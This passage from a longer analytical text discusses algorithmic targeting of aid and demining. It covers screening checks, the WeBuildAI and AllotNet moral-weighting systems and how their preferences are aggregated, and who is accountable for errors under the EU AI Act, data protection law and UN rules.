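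The rule also requires a minimum budget, which is $20,000 in this example. With less than that, the agency cannot afford to serve everyone above the line, so it should spend all its money on the riskiest households and visit nobody. Visits are also a waste if they cost at least as much as the aid. A $4 visit would make no sense for the $3 payments in the Indonesian experiment, however uncertain the ranking.

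For the Bangladesh programme, with visits at $1.25 and payments of roughly $230, the line would be above 0.99, so almost nobody should receive money without a visit. But those visits only supplied data for a proxy means test, which still missed about half of the poor households. An agency that enters the price of such a visit into the formula is assuming that the visit establishes whether a household is poor, when it only improves the estimate.

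### The test on Colombian demining records

Armed groups in Colombia have used landmines for decades to protect coca crops, smuggling routes and illegal mines, and they still lay new ones. The UN's mine action service reported 136 victims in 2025 (UNMAS, 2025) and another 54 in the first half of 2026 (UNMAS, 2026). The international treaty banning anti-personnel mines required Colombia to clear its mined areas by the end of 2025. The other member countries have extended the deadline to the end of 2030, but Colombia does not expect to finish by then either.

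Demining usually has three stages. In a non-technical survey, staff study records and ask residents where mines might be. In a technical survey, teams enter a suspected area with detectors, dogs or machines to confirm the danger. In clearance, deminers search all the ground in a confirmed area and remove what they find.

Mateo Dulce Rubio, one of the researchers behind the screening result, had already helped build a model that estimates where mines are likely to be. In *RELand*, Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023) divided 15 municipalities in the region of Antioquia into squares of 500 by 500 metres. Deminers had finished work in all 15. The researchers counted a square as contaminated if it overlapped a confirmed hazardous area or a cleared area where deminers had found mines. The data for each square included its distance from roads, coca crops and past mine incidents.

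Cortes-Gomez and colleagues trained new models on 14 of these municipalities and tested them on the other one, Granada, where about 10% of the 773 squares were contaminated. The simulated programme could send clearance teams to 10% of the squares, and could first check another 10% that it selected. The simulation checked a square by looking up the result that deminers had already recorded, without any new fieldwork.

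Without checks, 39% of the squares chosen by the best model were contaminated, and optimal checks raised this to 70%. A table in the same paper gives the starting figure as 36.7%, which would make the gain slightly larger. With optimal checks, the programme would have reached roughly 55 contaminated squares instead of 29.

Random checks raised precision only from 35% to 39%, but the researchers used a weaker model for this test, so the comparison is not quite fair. A rough calculation suggests that random checks would have added about six percentage points with the best model. Contamination is rare, and checking one square in ten at random finds only about a tenth of the contaminated squares.

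Centring the checks on the cut-off gave a precision of 63%, compared with 57% when they were all just below it. An agency without a statistician could therefore get about four fifths of the benefit from the simple centred rule. It would need to make many checks to match these results, since the simulation allowed one for every place.

The researchers ran a second test on 1.6 million records from an American census survey. With places for 30% of people and the same number of checks, the best model's precision rose from 65% to 80%. They describe the task as finding people on low incomes, but the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The test shows the method works on a large set of real records, but it has little to do with finding poor households.

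### When a check does not reveal the truth

Real surveys in Colombia are much less reliable than the lookup in the simulation. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025*, an independent assessment, found that civilian organisations cleared about 310,000 square metres of suspected or confirmed minefield in 2024, and that 49.6% of it contained no anti-personnel mines. Two of the five organisations found no such mines in any of the ground they cleared. Surveyors had marked all of this ground as dangerous, so about half of it, by area, was a false alarm.

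Technical surveys might have exposed some of the false alarms, but Colombia's civilian deminers do not use them. Armed groups make the mines by hand and lay them without a regular pattern, so a safe path through a field is little evidence that the ground beside it is safe. If full clearance is the only way to find out whether a field contains mines, a check costs as much as clearance. Under the cost rule, the agency should then skip the checks and clear the riskiest areas first.

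This also affects how to read the result for Granada. Some squares listed as contaminated may have contained no mines, because a confirmed hazardous area was enough for the label. So the 70% is the share of chosen squares that matched the records, which may differ from the share that would have injured someone.

For household aid, the closest equivalent to a full clearance is a long consumption survey, while the cheapest check is an officer rereading the file. If the file records only the roof, goats and children that produced a score of 0.6, the officer cannot tell which of the 100 identical families are poor without information from outside the file.

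Visitors make mistakes too. In the example with 200 free visits, suppose visitors misjudge one household in ten, whether or not it is in need, and the agency gives leftover places to the next households in the ranking. It then reaches about 318 needy households instead of 327. The number falls to 304 if visitors misjudge one in four, and to about 290 if they misjudge four in ten, when the visits achieve almost nothing. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues leave imperfect checks to future research, so an agency should measure how often its visitors are right before relying on the formula.

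### Random audits for households with low scores

The proof assumes the scores are the best possible. If the model is biased, the plan can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose 100 families live in a remote valley and 80 of them are poor, but the model gives every family a risk of 0.3. That is well below the band, so nobody visits them. The agency will record many corrections around the cut-off and none in the valley, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model works well there.

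Landmine models have a similar weakness. The distance to the nearest recorded incident predicts danger so well that a model can come to depend on it, and then give a low score to any minefield where nobody has reported an incident. Dulce Rubio and colleagues trained their model to depend less on distance by penalising it when the same rule worked in easy areas but failed in harder ones. In their model's ranking, an average of 132 uncontaminated squares came above each contaminated one, compared with 227 for a model that used only distance. But they report that models still have difficulty finding mines far from past incidents.

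The incident records have errors too. According to Mine Action Review, staff often entered the nearest town instead of the incident's actual location. In 2024, civilian deminers also found 149 suspected minefields that no record had listed.

An agency can look for such gaps by reserving some visits for randomly chosen cases, including those with very low scores, to check whether the low scores are right. In the worked example, using 50 of the 200 visits this way and placing the other 150 optimally would reach about 324 needy households, only three fewer than the best plan.

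*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a design for auditing AI outputs that an aid agency could adapt. Auditors first check ten random cases from every group, such as every score band. They then put most of the remaining checks where the first results were mixed, because the true rate is hardest to estimate in those groups. If auditors find five of ten households in need in one band and none of ten in another band of the same size, the first band gets about 2.4 times as many further visits. A small statistical correction ensures that the second band still gets some, since finding no needy households in ten visits does not prove that there are none.

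Sampling by score alone can still miss a small community. If the valley's families make up a tenth of the low-scoring households, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 35% of the time. Sampling each district separately as well would be better.

Random audits work less well for rare dangers. Only 1.6% of the squares in the Antioquia data were contaminated, so a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than one contaminated square on average. Talking to residents in places with no incident records would probably find more for the same money. Some searching of low-risk ground is still necessary, as an early field test of the RELand model shows. Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance*, reports that teams found three mines in an area the model had given priority. Without a comparable search of areas with low scores, this result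 cannot show how many mines the model missed.

A low score also cannot justify telling people their land is safe. The *Land Release Research Agenda* from GICHD, a Geneva centre that supports demining, defines land release as applying "all reasonable effort" to find and remove explosives or the suspicion of them. The score can help decide where teams go first, but areas they have not reached remain suspect.

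### Groups that the formula can leave out

The formula maximises the number of needy households served, regardless of which groups they belong to. This can be unfair even if every score is accurate. Suppose an agency has detailed data on most households but almost none on 100 families who recently fled their homes. Half of these families are in need, but with so little data the model can at best give each one a risk of 0.5. That is too low for a visit in the worked example, so none of the 50 needy families is served.

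The agency could correct this and still serve almost as many needy households. Suppose these 100 families replace 100 of the original 1,000 households, and the agency sets aside 20 of its 200 visits for them. Those visits would find about ten families in need, and the total number of needy households served would fall by less than one, because the visits given up elsewhere were at the bottom of the band, where they did the least good. Reserving visits for a group with much lower risks would reduce the total more.

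In Colombia, data on mines are poorest where insecurity has kept survey teams out. Mine Action Review lists 102 such municipalities where the authorities suspect mines, most of them in Indigenous reserves or the territories of Afro-Colombian communities. Models learn from the easier municipalities, which have already been cleared. Reserving human checks for the Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities would be fair, but teams could carry them out only where they can get in safely.

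Communities also want to know why another area comes first. Dulce Rubio writes that demining organisations asked for a model they could explain, because they have to justify their priorities to residents. The screening plan would also require explaining why a comfortable family just above the band would receive aid without questions, while one just inside it would lose its place after a visit.

Because the formula defines need as yes or no, it also treats a family that has not eaten for two days the same as one slightly below the poverty line, and a mined school path the same as a mined hillside that nobody uses. A Colombian standard adopted in 2024 allows teams to deal with specific dangers near schools, roads and water sources without clearing the whole municipality first. An agency could build such priorities into the formula by giving some cases more weight, but people would first have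 to agree on how much more a school path should count.

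## AllotNet and WeBuildAI: whose moral judgement sets the ranking

Every list of aid recipients depends on moral judgements, like deciding how much more a mined school path should count than a mined hillside. Suppose an agency has $1,000. It could give $100 each to ten families who are skipping meals, or $500 each to two families who have nothing left to eat or sell. With better data, the agency would know more about these twelve families, but it would still have to decide whether to help the larger group or the worse-off one.

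Designers often settle such questions without discussing them. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on algorithms that allocate scarce help, such as hospital care, organs and disaster relief. Some algorithms put the most vulnerable people first, while others favour those who will do best afterwards or gain most from the help. Only about a third of the papers considered ethics when choosing an algorithm's goal.

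Rules with different goals can have nearly identical code. In *FairFRESH* (2026), a system for sharing out a household's food, the rule that maximises total benefit and the rule that prioritises the worst-off member follow the same procedure and differ only in whom they serve next. A neutral-sounding goal can also produce unfair results. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) describes a hypothetical food bank whose algorithm aims to give the most food to the most people. It gives everyone the smallest possible portion except the last visitor, who gets all the rest.

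Two projects have tried to take these choices out of the programmer's hands and base them on other people's moral judgements.

### How a food charity's supporters built its ranking

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. Volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers chose each destination, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose a convenient destination, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) reports a similar imbalance in a programme that finds food banks for rejected truckloads.

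Sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people involved with the charity how to balance the two. Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) each helped build a model of their own priorities.

Participants answered 40 to 50 questions that each described two invented organisations and asked which should get a donation. The organisations differed in driving time, local poverty, time since their last donation and a few other respects. A computer then estimated the weights that best explained each person's answers. Most participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten thought the computer's weights represented them better and five preferred their own rule.

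When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda count. If there are m possible recipients, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. The dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues weighted the votes by group, using the average of how much influence participants said each group should have: 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Each staff member therefore had about 15% of the vote, and each person from a recipient organisation had 3%.

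The researchers tested the result in a simulation using 1,760 past donations, allowing for opening hours and types of food. The half of the organisations that received least would have had about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. Food would have gone to somewhat poorer areas, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation could not show whether each organisation would have accepted the delivery.

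Building the models also showed staff that they disagreed with one another, for example about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. One manager's answers to the paired questions produced a model that gave most weight to travel time, while the model from her written rule favoured poor areas. She chose the first as more realistic, but someone who had seen only the second would have described her values differently.

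The clients who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that clients seldom know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke on their behalf. One of the eight recipient organisations was an animal shelter, which therefore had more direct influence on the ranking than any client. All but one of the participants were white, and those who answered a demographic survey had an average household income of $65,700. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version. This seems feasible, since Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) already counted clients among the people who make decisions about its programmes.

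### What became of WeBuildAI

Lee and colleagues intended to try the system in the field next. The charity's software platform, Food Rescue Hero, later introduced a ranked list for dispatchers, called Suggested Nonprofits, after research with Lee. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool first removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. The account does not mention models of participants' priorities or votes.

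In 2019, the charity's staff gave the most weight to distance and time since the last donation, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly across factors that included poverty and access to food. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little poverty and access to food counted in the staff's models. Food Rescue Hero says it left out local figures on food insecurity because they do not cover all the areas where its partners work. That is a good practical reason, but the current tool is still closer to the staff's priorities than to the whole group's.

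A lead dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue says the tool helps spread food to newer and underserved organisations, though the account includes no figures. Participants might reasonably ask what their hours of work changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) favours public participation and cites WeBuildAI as evidence for it, but warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can wear people out.

### How combining preferences can produce a rule few people hold

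Even if every client had voted, the method of combining their views could have produced a result that few of them wanted. Suppose half of 100 respondents care only about how hungry a family is, and the other half only about how many children it has. Averaging their weights makes hunger and children count equally. One family scores 10 for hunger and 0 for children, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 6 and 6. The averaged rule puts the third family first, with 6 points against 5 for each of the others, although no respondent would have ranked it first.

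The Borda count can also overrule a majority. In this example, 100 people rank three villages:

| Village | Ranking by 60 people | Ranking by 40 people | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Third | 120 |
| B | Second | First | 140 |
| C | Third | Second | 40 |

Village B wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. Without C on the list, A would win by 60 votes to 40. Everyone ranks C below B, yet including C changes the winner, so whoever draws up the list has some power over the outcome.

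A community might prefer a compromise like B, which nobody ranks last, to a choice that 40% of its members like least. But people should know that they are getting a compromise. In the WeBuildAI trial, the twelve suggestions often did not include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

A machine-learning model can also average people's views without anyone deciding to hold a vote. Researchers commonly train a model on people's choices between pairs of options so that it gives each option a single score. If people choose differently for reasons missing from the data, the scores amount to a Borda count of their views. Nowak (2026) cites this result in *AllotNet* as the reason for building a model that keeps several sets of moral weights.

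### How AllotNet turns moral choices into a spending plan

AllotNet starts with Allot, an online study in which people divide aid money when there is never enough for everyone. A session has 27 dilemmas and takes about 40 minutes. Participants choose whom to help, and in some dilemmas they can split the money or refuse all the options. Each option has scores on seven ethical criteria, which participants do not see until the end. Nowak is keeping the names of the criteria secret until August 2030 so that they do not influence future participants. This is reasonable for an experiment, but until then outsiders cannot judge whether the criteria are the right ones.

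The choice model has eight sets of moral weights. For each participant, it estimates how much each set matters from details such as language, country, assigned role and speed of answering. Apart from a small correction, it works like this:

score of an option = g₁ × (its score under set 1) + … + g₈ × (its score under set 8)

chance of choosing an option = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all the options)

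The g's are shares that add up to 1. The second line turns scores into probabilities, so a small difference in score means a nearly even chance and a large one means a near-certain choice. Suppose there are only two sets of weights. Under the first, which emphasizes severe need, family A scores 3.0 and family B 2.1. Under the second, which emphasizes the chance of recovery, A scores 1.8 and B 3.1. For a participant with shares of 70% and 30%, A's combined score is 2.64 and B's is 2.40, so the model predicts a 56% chance of choosing A.

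This preserves disagreements that a single set of weights would hide, but only those that follow from the recorded details. Two people with the same recorded details get the same mixture even if their values differ.

A written formula scores an aid agency's households on ethical criteria, using an intake form that covers food, income, shelter, disability and similar facts. The formula includes its own value judgements. In its hardship index, for example, the gap between a family's income and its basic costs counts four times as much as the state of its shelter. That ratio comes from Nowak, not from the people who answered the dilemmas. Two of the seven criteria get the same value for every household, so they cannot affect the ranking.

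AllotNet also excludes from aid decisions any preference respondents show for people like themselves or for particular groups of recipients. Most aid workers would agree, since impartiality requires it. But it means somebody has decided which of the public's moral judgements to follow and which to discard as bias.

Finally, a planner allocates the budget. It considers up to 81 plans for each household, which vary in size, length, payment schedule and whether the family gets cash, vouchers or food. A second model predicts how each plan would change the household's situation. The planner values a plan by how much need it removes, using one set of weights for the seven criteria, and lowers that value if the improvement is unlikely to last. It then divides the value by the plan's cost and funds the plans with the highest ratios until the budget runs out. Because the planner uses only one set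 of weights, Nowak has a person settle the disagreements that the choice model preserved.

### Why the neediest households can miss out

Nowak ran the planner on 400,000 simulated households with a budget of $12 million. It chose plans for 109,650 of them. Of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores, only 384 received one. Three of the simulated households show why:

| | Household A | Household B | Household C |
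|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by moral score | 4 | 281 | 221,544 |
| Share of basic costs it cannot cover | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Basic costs per month | $78.50 | $271.97 | $106.13 |
| Plan, for three months | $32.10 a month | None | $5.90 a month |
| Total cost of the plan | $125.01 | – | $40.12 |
| Value of the plan | 0.343 | – | 0.370 |
| Value per $100 | 0.274 | – | 0.922 |

Household C needs so little that a very small payment covers its whole need, and the planner scores this slightly higher than covering half of Household A's much larger gap. More than half of the $40.12 goes on administration, and the family receives less than $18.

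Household B can cover almost none of its basic costs, but it is expensive to help. Under the planner's cost rules, its cheapest cash plan would cost about $445, as much as eleven plans like C's. To match even A's value for money, B's plan would need a value of about 1.22, more than three times the value of A's plan.

B is an extreme case, because Nowak picked the most expensive household without a plan among the top 1,000, but the pattern is general. The 616 top households without a plan had almost the same median moral score as the 384 with one, though their median basic costs were 55% higher, mainly because they were larger families.

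The seven criteria describe how badly off a household is, but not how many people live in it, so meeting the same share of basic costs has the same value for eight people as for two. By Nowak's formula, eight adults have about 3.2 times the basic costs of two, so helping the larger household looks like poor value. But it has four times as many people, so helping it costs about a fifth less per person. A planner that counted people instead of households would tend to favour the larger household. No respondent chose to count households, because the criteria gave them no way to express a preference between the two.

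In a smaller simulation with 10,000 households, the planner helped 2,688 of them, while a rule that gave full payments to the families with the worst diets could afford to help only 887. The planner also predicted a larger improvement in diets for the same money. But only 71 cents of each dollar reached families, compared with 87 cents under the simpler rule, partly because small plans are expensive to administer.

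The planner had mixed results on real survey data. Among displaced households in Kismayo, Somalia, it left out 23% of those with serious food insecurity, compared with 43% for the worst-diets rule. Among refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, it left out 64%, compared with 38% for the worst-diets rule, though the measure of food insecurity there relied partly on figures from the Kismayo survey.

Nowak suggests using the moral score to decide who is eligible and the planner only to choose each family's package. This would keep a household like C from getting money before B, but an eligible small family would still come before an equally needy large one. An agency that objects to this needs to change the value formula to account for family size, or reserve part of the budget for large families.

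### Evidence from simulated people and 12 testers

AllotNet has not yet learned from any real moral judgements. Nowak invented eight groups of people with different moral weights, simulated about 5.6 million survey sessions from them, and tested whether the model could recover the weights. The model recovered the order of importance of the seven criteria exactly and passed all 16 planned checks.

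This shows that the software can find moral weights in a very large survey if people choose the way the model assumes. The simulated people did, since they used weighted sums and had eight moral outlooks. Real people might hold that no number of small benefits can outweigh a child's death, and a weighted sum cannot fully represent that view. The effects of aid on households also come from a simulator, so the planner's results are predictions about a simulated world.

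The only human data are 206 responses from 12 testers, six of whom finished. Most of the testers were members of the project team or their acquaintances. Nowak excludes these responses from the research and writes, "Nothing here is yet a finding about people." Even the full study will probably be too small for AllotNet in its present form, so Nowak plans to compare it with an older statistical method that needs less data.

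### A queue that rejects nobody

Nowak's main safeguard is that the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. This has some value because a household without a plan remains in the queue, and a person who can be asked for reasons must make the final decision.

But when the budget is fixed, a household's place in the queue determines whether it gets help. In the large simulation, 272,508 households could not cover their basic costs, and about 163,000 of them received no plan. The software had rejected none of them, but the planner had allocated all but $4 of the $12 million to other households. A reviewer who wanted to help household B would have to take about $445 from families who already had plans. Most reviewers would probably leave the queue as it was, especially with so many cases. Spending five minutes on each of the 109,650 plans would take one person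 more than five years.

Reviewers might also assume that the families at the top of the queue are the neediest, when the planner ranks them by value for money. Nowak says reviewers need to know this. Reviewers can see how a household got its need score, but the model that predicts each plan's effects is much harder to explain.

Reviewers could do more good by starting with the 616 high-scoring households that had no plan. At half an hour each, this would take one person about eight weeks. Going by the median figures, covering half of these families' gaps for three months would cost roughly $155,000, or 1.3% of the budget. That money would otherwise pay for about 1,400 average plans, so the agency would be choosing to help fewer households to reach some of the neediest. A person should make that choice openly and set the money aside before the planner runs, because otherwise the reviewing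 officer will have to find money that the software has already allocated.

### Whether survey respondents can speak for aid recipients

Nowak wants any rule written in code to reflect the judgement of many cultures. Allot is available in English, Russian, Spanish, French, Arabic and Portuguese, which is a wide range for such a study. But it leaves out Bengali, Burmese and Somali, the main languages of three countries where agencies already use algorithms to plan aid. Participants are also unpaid and need an internet connection and 40 minutes to spare.

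The study does not plan to recruit vulnerable people. This protects them from pressure to take part, but the people most likely to need aid may not be among those whose judgements will train the model. Other participants answer in a role the study assigns them, so they can imagine choosing between two hungry families but will not live near the one that gets nothing.

Recipients and their neighbours may see hardship that a formula omits or underweights, such as debt among Syrian refugees in Lebanon or widowhood in Bangladeshi villages. If a survey describes every option by fixed criteria, the responses cannot show that a criterion is missing.

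Recipients disagree with one another, and each has an interest in a rule that favours families like their own. Donors and taxpayers also have a legitimate say in how an agency spends their money. These are good reasons to consult other people as well, but they do not justify leaving recipients out. An agency could recruit recipients at random, pay them, consult them in their own languages, and publish their answers separately before combining them with anyone else's. Where the groups disagree, the agency would have to explain whose view it followed.

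Some work of this kind is under way for refugee camps. In *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, Dekker argues for designing algorithms with people from government and society, and uses a tool for managing camp supplies as a case study.

### The case for and against putting moral weights in code

The best argument for writing moral weights into software is that they affect decisions anyway. Pittsburgh's dispatchers had priorities before anyone modelled them, but did not know how much those priorities differed. Once a rule is explicit, an agency can apply it equally to every family and test it before anyone loses aid. Nowak could count the 616 needy households without a plan because the planner followed a written rule, and a similar count would be hard to make if the decisions had come from the habits of a hundred field officers.

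One objection is that expressing moral priorities as numbers implies more certainty than anyone has. The manager in Pittsburgh gave two different sets of priorities when asked in two ways within one study, and a third way might have produced another. The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that no method of combining people's rankings meets every reasonable standard of fairness, so choosing a method is itself a moral decision. Participants in Allot are told at the end that dividing a choice into seven criteria is a value judgement too, but an officer who sees only the finished queue would not be told this.

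Moral weights can also give an agency undeserved authority. A refugee could complain about a decision the agency attributed to its director, but "the judgement of many cultures" sounds harder to challenge, even if the respondents never considered family size and the director chose the planner's goal.

These objections apply most strongly to software that claims to have discovered what people value. They are weaker against an agency that writes down its priorities, acknowledges them as its own and shows their effects. The agency could present the cases of households A, B and C at a meeting of recipients, explain that the current rule helps A and C but not B, and ask whether that is right. People who could not say how much weight to give "severity" might still have a clear answer.

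## Who answers for the decision: law, policy and the duties of reviewers

Even an agency that sets its priorities openly will leave out some families by mistake, and someone has to answer for that. Usually several people contributed to the mistake, and the one who signed the list may have had the least power to prevent it.

### One mistake and five parties

Suppose a charity uses a software company's model to choose 3,000 households to receive cash. Household F's only earner has died, so a field worker leaves the "earners" box blank. The software used to count a blank as no earners, but since a routine update it has treated it as missing data and filled in the average. Household F drops from 2,850th place to 3,200th and receives no cash.

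| Who | Part in the mistake | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Changed what a blank means without telling its clients | The charity, if the contract allows it |
| Charity's data team | Tested the original model but not the update | Their manager |
| Approving officer | Signed the list after one afternoon's review | Their manager |
| Charity's leaders | Allowed one afternoon and paid for no further tests | The board, the donor and possibly a court |
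| Donor | Insisted on payment by the end of the month and would not fund home visits | Its taxpayers or supporters |

Household F was not among the 3,000 names on the list the officer reviewed, so reading those names more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. The data team could have found it quickly by ranking the families with both versions of the software and comparing the two rankings.

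Each party can truthfully say that another could have prevented the mistake. Household F has no contract with the company, cannot vote in the donor's country and probably does not know that the software changed.

### A named person, or a scapegoat

One solution is to make a particular person responsible for each decision, as the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's May 2026 guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, recommends for every decision that AI informs. Unlike a computer, a person can explain a decision to a family and can be dismissed for a mistake. If nobody is responsible for a decision, the staff at each stage can assume that somebody else has checked it.

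The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of this approach in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In one of Elish's cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the operators took much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

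The approving officer could easily end up in the same position. The charity could cite the officer's signature, discipline the officer and keep handling updates the same way. A new officer would then sign next month's list with the same mistake in it.

Elish's objection is strongest when one signature determines both who must explain a decision and who deserves blame for it. Household F needs one person who must explain what happened and get it corrected. That person should be able to pause the model, order a new test and release money, so the programme's director would be a better choice than the approving officer. Whether the officer deserves blame depends on what a careful person could have noticed with the same file, time and authority. An officer who had read about the death in household F and ignored it would deserve some blame.

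### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk. One such use, listed in point 5(a) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it. The point applies only to systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. According to *Recital 58* on the same site, this use is high-risk because applicants typically depend on the assistance and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

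Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from being classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives that classification to a tool that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, and to a system that prioritises applications for income support when resources are limited. The second is very close to how aid agencies rank families.

The stricter duties do not apply to some tools, such as software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must still review the relevant information in the reports. This condition will be hard to enforce, since people use summaries to avoid reading the full reports. Forecasts of flood-prone regions also fall outside the neighbouring rule on emergency services, and point 5(a) concerns individual people. The Act would therefore probably not treat a hunger map or a flood trigger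 as high-risk, although either can determine whether a whole district gets help. The Commission's guidelines on these categories were still a draft open to comment when the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarised them in its *Essential Services Spotlight*, so the details may change.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make proper oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to override its output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

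If these rules covered household F's case, the company would have to explain how its software handles a blank, and the charity would need a trained reviewer who could reject the result. But the duty on automation bias only requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. A charity could send its officer on a course about automation bias and then give the officer 3,000 names to approve by evening. The officer's awareness would be poor evidence that the review works, in line with Green's critique of oversight rules.

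### When the duties begin, and whom they miss

The duties for point 5(a) were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards.

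The duties apply to systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that installs a ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

The same law weakened a training duty that applies to organisations using AI for any purpose. They previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now must take measures to help them develop it. The duty does apply to a charity based in the EU, but one short course might satisfy it.

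Many charities will never have to meet the high-risk duties when they choose aid recipients, because they do not act for a public authority. If a Danish charity used ranking software to decide on a city's behalf which asylum seekers qualify for housing assistance, the software would be high-risk. If the charity used the same software to rank families in Somalia for aid funded by private donors, point 5(a) would not apply, although those families might depend on the charity even more. A government grant makes the answer less clear, since a charity can accept public money and still choose recipients independently.

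The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Togo's phone model would count as AI, but the points system that local experts designed for food parcels in Lebanon probably would not, even though a household can lose just as much aid under either.

EU data protection law binds the Danish charity even when it handles the data of people in Somalia. The law restricts significant decisions made solely by computer, and when it allows them, it usually gives people a right to human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a charity could not avoid the rule by having an officer sign off on every score without looking.

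### Why a family cannot sue a UN agency

In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several databases to look for fraud. The court found that SyRI violated the right to private life. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a paper for Access Now (Coppi, 2026), also mentions American rulings that algorithms for allocating health benefits had violated people's right to a fair process.

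A refugee whom a UN agency wrongly leaves out has no comparable route. A 1946 convention protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. WFP has its headquarters in Rome, but even if a regulator decided that the AI Act covered WFP's targeting, an Italian court probably could not enforce the decision without the agency's consent.

The convention does require the UN to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as those over contracts. A software company can usually take its dispute with a UN agency to arbitration, and a UNHCR employee can challenge a dismissal before the UN Dispute Tribunal. A refugee can use neither, and normally has only the agency's own complaints process.

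Haiti shows how far the immunity extends. UN peacekeepers brought cholera there in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the UN was immune from their lawsuit even if it had failed to offer them another way to settle the dispute.

Without immunity, a government hosting refugees could use its own courts to obtain a UN agency's records or force the agency to favour certain groups. But the UN could keep this protection and still let families take their complaints to an independent panel that could order a new assessment. Ordinary charities generally have no such immunity, though a family in Somalia would find it very hard to sue one in Copenhagen.

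### What organisations promise in their own policies

Where recipients cannot go to court, they depend largely on an organisation's own rules. These rules can bind staff, who may lose their jobs for breaking them, without giving recipients any enforceable rights.

The UN system's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in 2022, call for human oversight and, as a general rule, bar organisations from leaving decisions that affect fundamental rights to AI. Under the principles, organisations should also tell people when AI has informed a decision about their benefits and give them access to the reasons. No outside body can enforce the principles, and they leave each agency to decide who reviews decisions and how much time that person gets.

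*Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) describes the AI policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as a practical framework, with requirements based on principles such as precaution, explainability and accountability. The policy is internal, so ICRC staff have to follow it, but it does not give a family refused aid a case in court.

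Charities have made voluntary commitments too. Members of NetHope, a technology network for aid organisations, have promised in a code of conduct to coordinate how they vet and buy AI tools. This could help them bargain with companies, but the code does not cover how an officer should review a list. World Vision's *In the Race for Achieving Aid Efficiency with AI*, an opinion article by one of the charity's directors and two co-authors, goes further. It argues that no algorithm should have the final say over a family's aid and that complaint systems must work in practice, but it does not commit World Vision to anything.

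The table compares the rules and proposals that are most specific about review:

| Rule or proposal | Status | Reviewer's authority | Record | Remedy for the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 | A trained person can override the output or stop the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | An explanation of AI's role, and a complaint to a regulator |
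| EU data protection law | Binding now | A person can usually review a solely automated decision | Evidence that the organisation complied | Contesting the decision, complaining to a regulator or seeking compensation |
| UN principles | Voluntary | Human oversight, without a specified reviewer | Audits and impact assessments | Access to the reasons, but no outside tribunal |
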